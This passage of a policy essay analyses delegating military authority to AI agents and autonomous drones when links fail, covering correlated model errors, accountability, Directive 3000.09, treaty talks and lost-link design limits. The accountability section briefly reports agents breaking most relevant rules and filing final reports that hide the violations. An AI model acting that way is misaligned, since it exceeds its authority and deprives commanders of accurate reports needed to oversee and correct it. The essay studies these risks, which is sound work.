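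*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the extreme form of this concern, in which institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors. In practice, copies' errors seem to be less correlated than that. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. By a standard formula, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

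The middle column of the table applies that figure to the officers' 4% error rate. It assumes that all ten copies share one outcome 68% of the time and err independently the rest of the time, which is a simple way to produce a correlation of 0.68.

| | Independent officers | Copies with correlation 0.68 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten errs | 33.5% | 13.4% | 4% |
| Two that must agree both err | 0.16% | 2.8% | 4% |
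| All ten err | Almost never | 2.7% | 4% |

We can't assume that the 0.68 figure applies to military decisions. Some forecasting questions are hard for everyone, so people would miss many of the same ones. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models' apparent correlation depends on what researchers choose to count as independent.

Real copies would also rarely receive the same input, since agents on two ships get different radar returns. Even with the same question, a language model's answers can vary, because it normally generates its words partly at random. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five runs of a prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, though some of that variation may have come from shuffling the order of the options. An army could reduce the variation by removing the randomness, but then the copies would be more likely to share their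 errors.

Using several different models would probably help, as long as they don't share the same weaknesses. Officers aren't fully independent either, because they learn the same doctrine, and a false warning that reaches every headquarters pushes them all toward the same mistake.

An enemy makes the problem of identical copies worse. An enemy who finds a false signal that deceives one copy can send it to all of them, whereas ten officers might interpret the same signal differently.

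### Who answers for an act that no person chose?

When an officer misuses advance authority, at least two people have made decisions. The president decided to give the authority, and the officer decided to use it. Feaver and Geers point out that elected civilians keep the legal authority even when a commander holds it in practice, so the president must still answer for giving it to the officer. If an AI agent acts in the officer's place, no person has decided to use the authority.

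In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can't fairly be blamed for a learning machine whose behavior they couldn't predict or control. He called this a responsibility gap. Blaming the machine achieves little, because it can't suffer punishment or make amends.

The law of war can hold commanders criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes. This rule fits an AI agent badly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, which usually requires a guilty mind. It also requires effective control, which a commander may lose when communication with the agent is lost.

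The officer who granted the authority can still answer for his own decisions. He chose the agent's task and limits, and he decided whether the tests were good enough. He could hardly call another violation unforeseeable if the model had broken 89.7% of the relevant rules in a published experiment.

The harder case is a commander who took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Navies often hold a captain responsible for whatever happens on the ship, even if somebody else made the mistake. An army could likewise hold officers responsible for whatever their AI agents do, which would give officers a strong reason to grant authority sparingly. But this is fair only if the officer could have refused to use the agent and knew enough about it to judge it. Otherwise he takes the blame for choices made by the developer, who probably knew more about the model, or by the superiors who told him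 to use it.

Anyone investigating such a case will need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the *Unfinished-Bench* tasks, Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often failed to disclose the violation, so a commander who relied on those reports might never learn of a violation he was accountable for.

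## What limits apply when a machine loses its link, and which could work?

US policy doesn't require an autonomous weapon to stop just because it has lost contact with its operator. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023.

### The Pentagon's directive

In 2012 the Department of Defense set a rule for lost links that covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only what a person has selected. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon could not engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone could finish attacking a target its operator had already selected, but it couldn't choose a new one itself.

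The policy section of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits that sentence but has a more general rule for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

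A drone without a link can't receive any input, so it must stop before it exceeds its limits. This rule lets it continue alone while it stays within them.

Much of the old restriction still applies because of how the terms are defined. A weapon that starts choosing targets when its link drops counts as having an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must normally approve any weapon with such a mode before development and again before fielding.

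Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Pentagon can no longer field such weapons if they are "unbounded in time and geography". But the policy gives no figures, so a week and a whole province could count as limits. He also notes that the standard for testing is softer. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

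Some defensive weapons don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. The 2012 version exempted them only if they were in the same place as the people they protected, so someone could switch them off by hand. The 2023 version dropped this condition for weapons on a network. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may still fire when the network is down and nobody is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but a fault could also set the weapon off and kill people.

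That reading is open to dispute. The exemption is for "operator-supervised" weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes supervision as the ability to monitor and halt an attack, which an operator loses when the network is down. The policy section leaves unclear whether the weapon needs a supervisor only when officials approve it or also when it fires.

The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone.

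The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by wire. It therefore doesn't cover the Army's network-defense agents, and it probably doesn't cover piloted fiber-optic drones.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. Horowitz (2025), who was the official in charge of the 2023 update, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

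Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and officials have since declined to discuss particular weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was September 3, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December, so it isn't known whether the 2023 wording will remain. The defense secretary must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, so their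 members may learn of it before the public does.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the deadline a week after the memorandum. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an incident, hoping the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

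Others were less worried. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but would still like Congress to write the human role into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months.

Congress had competing texts by then. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 as part of the annual defense bill. That version would write the review process into law and require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

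Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it would have more discretion. Several Democratic senators introduced stricter bills. As of the summer, it was unclear whether the Senate's language would become law.

None of the Senate's safeguards that Liang lists deals directly with a lost link. A supervisor can't send a stop command without a link, so a fail-safe helps only if the weapon stops by itself. The bill seems to let the Pentagon decide whether it should.

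### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further away. The 128 countries that have ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*.

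*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text on the last night of the UN talks. At about two in the morning, the draft said states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The final text says states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for an organization that wants a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports the same outcome, with a target of 2028.

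Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States has long opposed a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk.

Supporters of a treaty could try to write one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A treaty without them might still discourage other countries from buying such weapons, but it wouldn't bind two of the main countries developing them.

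A proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, bears more directly on lost links. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026).

### What nuclear powers have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but mostly in non-binding documents. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

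President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. Russia was not a party to either statement.

The word "informing" in the 2022 paper could include the systems that warn of an attack, but the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government could therefore let AI judge whether missiles were coming and still comply with the Lima statement.

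Neither statement rules out predelegation to humans. Eisenhower predelegated to human commanders, and the Soviet reserve command post had a human crew. A president could let a general who has lost contact launch nuclear weapons without breaking either promise.

A US State Department draft of a broader declaration on military AI, from February 2023, included a similar promise of human control over nuclear use. The version issued that November left it out. A year later, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service.

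The Senate committee's bill would be stronger because it would legally prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned.

### Six choices for a drone that loses its link

Giving a machine authority involves six choices: what triggers the authority, what the machine may do, where, for how long, how many times, and what happens when contact returns. Suppose an armed drone with four missiles patrols around an airfield at 90 kilometers per hour. Its link drops at noon and returns at 12:20.

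| Choice | Narrow grant | Broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Link down for two minutes, and an aircraft is flying at the airfield | Link down for ten seconds |
| Permitted acts | Shoot down uncrewed aircraft | Attack any vehicle or aircraft it classes as hostile |
| Area | Within 3 kilometers of the airfield | Anywhere it can reach |
| Duration | Until 12 minutes after the link drops, then land | Until the fuel runs out |
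| Number of uses | One missile | All four missiles |
| When contact returns | Authority ends, and the drone reports and waits | Authority continues until an operator cancels it |

Under the narrow grant, the drone can fire only between 12:02 and 12:12, and only if it detects an approaching aircraft. Under the broad grant, it can fire almost from the start and may still be searching for targets after 12:20.

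A circle with a radius of 3 kilometers covers about 28 square kilometers. In 20 minutes the drone could fly 30 kilometers, which puts about 2,800 square kilometers within reach, or 100 times the area. It couldn't search all of that, but it might search any part of it. Officers can close the airspace over 28 square kilometers and warn everyone who flies there, but they can't do so for an area the size of a small province.

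Suppose that under the broad grant the drone meets ten harmless objects of the permitted types, and has a 2% chance of attacking each by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Under the narrow grant it might meet only one such object, so the chance is 2%.

These figures depend on how well the software recognizes targets, which may be worse in battle than in tests. The limit on missiles doesn't, so even if the software fails completely, the drone can make at most one wrongful attack under the narrow grant and four under the broad one. The time limit is equally simple to enforce, because the drone needs only a clock. The area limit is weaker, because an enemy can mislead the drone about its location by faking satellite navigation signals.

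The narrow grant gives up some protection. If an attack is equally likely at any moment during the 20 minutes, half of all attacks will come when the drone has no authority to respond. If four enemy drones come at once, the defending drone can stop only one. These gaps may be acceptable at an airfield with other defenses, but much less so if the drone is the only defense.

The drone also needs careful rules for when contact returns, even if its authority ends then, as it did for Eisenhower's commanders. If the clock and the missile count reset after every outage, the drone could fire all four missiles over four outages. Both limits should apply to the whole flight. The drone should also report what it has done before it takes new orders, because the operator's information is 20 minutes old.

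Even a target that a person has chosen needs a time limit. In Just Security's example of the scattering tank formation, scouts had spotted the tanks 20 minutes before the launch. At 30 kilometers per hour, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where they were seen, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The 2012 rule would have let the swarm attack them because a person had selected them, but the swarm might not be able to tell them from other tanks.

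The directive's policy section requires limits on time and area, two of the six choices. Its phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could cover a limit on the number of shots, but the section doesn't require one.

### A trigger the enemy can pull

An enemy with a good enough jammer can choose when the link goes down, even though the designer of a lost-link trigger sets how long it must be down. In the model of delegation, *d* and *f* both become 1 if the enemy can always jam the link, just as they do if the link is always too slow. The gain is then 0.80 and the harm is 1.98.

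In effect, the drone now has standing authority, because the condition no longer restrains it. A longer delay before the authority begins would keep brief everyday faults from triggering it, but the enemy could jam for longer.

An enemy might trigger the authority to lure the drone into attacking a civilian vehicle or an allied aircraft, as Gallego fears. He might also want to make his opponent appear to have fired first, or to get the drone to waste its missiles on decoys before the real attack.

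Sending the drone home when the link fails creates the opposite problem, because an enemy can interrupt the patrol by jamming the link. If landing, checking and relaunching the drone takes 40 minutes, two minutes of jamming can open a 40-minute gap, and the enemy can repeat this with little effort every time the drone returns. A drone that circles and keeps watch until its fuel runs low is harder to remove this way, even if it isn't allowed to fire.

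The flight home can also be dangerous. Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told a newspaper that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then faked its navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system indicated it was at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the Iranian account remains unconfirmed. The method is at least possible in principle, since University of Texas researchers misdirected a small civilian drone with false satellite signals in 2012.

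If the drone's authority ends when contact returns, an enemy can also disarm it by imitating the operator, so the drone has to check who is calling. A designer could require strong proof for an order to fire and weaker proof for an order to stop. That would make the drone easier to disarm but harder to misuse, which is sensible if a wrongful attack would do more harm than a missed one.

### Which remedies help?

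Designers can require independent evidence of an attack, restrict the machine to defensive acts, or improve the link. The table compares these remedies in the same model, assuming an enemy can jam the existing link at will, in peace or war.

| What the drone may do when cut off | Expected gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the lost link alone | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| Act only with independent evidence of attack | 0.64 | 0.10 |
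| Take only defensive acts | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Act only with evidence, and only defensively | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Act on the lost link alone, with a radio the enemy can block one time in five | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The numbers are illustrative. I assume that sensors detect 80% of real attacks and falsely report an attack in one of every 1,000 peaceful periods, and that the drone acts whenever they report an attack. I also assume that defensive acts prevent half as much loss as other acts and do a tenth of the harm.

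Independent evidence gives the best balance of gain and harm in the table, but only if the enemy can't fake it. If the enemy fakes it in one period out of 100, the expected harm rises to about 0.99 and the drone does more harm than good. Adding the defensive limit keeps the harm in that case to about 0.10, against a gain of 0.32.

Some evidence is much harder to fake. An enemy can fake an alarm message without attacking anything, but he has to send something through the air to imitate an aircraft flying at the airfield. He could use a cheap decoy, but if the drone shoots it down, the airfield loses a missile and nobody dies. The safest combination is therefore a trigger and a permitted act that do little harm when the machine is fooled.

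"Defensive" needs a precise meaning, because the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was acting in self-defense. The narrow grant limits the drone to targeting uncrewed aircraft in closed airspace, which protects better than a general permission to defend itself.

The last row understates the value of a better radio, because leaders can order the response themselves when the link works. If they always give the right order, a radio that works four times in five saves up to 0.80 per period (0.01 × 0.8 × 100) without any delegation, which is more than the net benefit of any other row. A better radio also makes both tricks harder, because the enemy has to cut the link to set the drone off or send it home.

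Near an airfield, such a link may not be very expensive. By the same arithmetic as for attack drones, replacing an operator 10 kilometers away with a relay 1 kilometer away shrinks the jammer's range from about 316 meters to about 32. But the enemy can attack the relay, and there may be nowhere to put one near a drone deep in hostile territory.

AI agents that defend computer networks have a similar weakness. The US Army has considered giving its agents more freedom during a war or a flood of attacks, but an intruder can start a flood himself. If the agents respond by disconnecting servers, he can use them to shut down the network he is attacking. The Army could let an agent lock accounts freely, since locked accounts can be unlocked, but require a person to confirm each server disconnection after the first. It could also require confirmation from a sensor on a separate network, so that the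 intruder would have to break into that network too.
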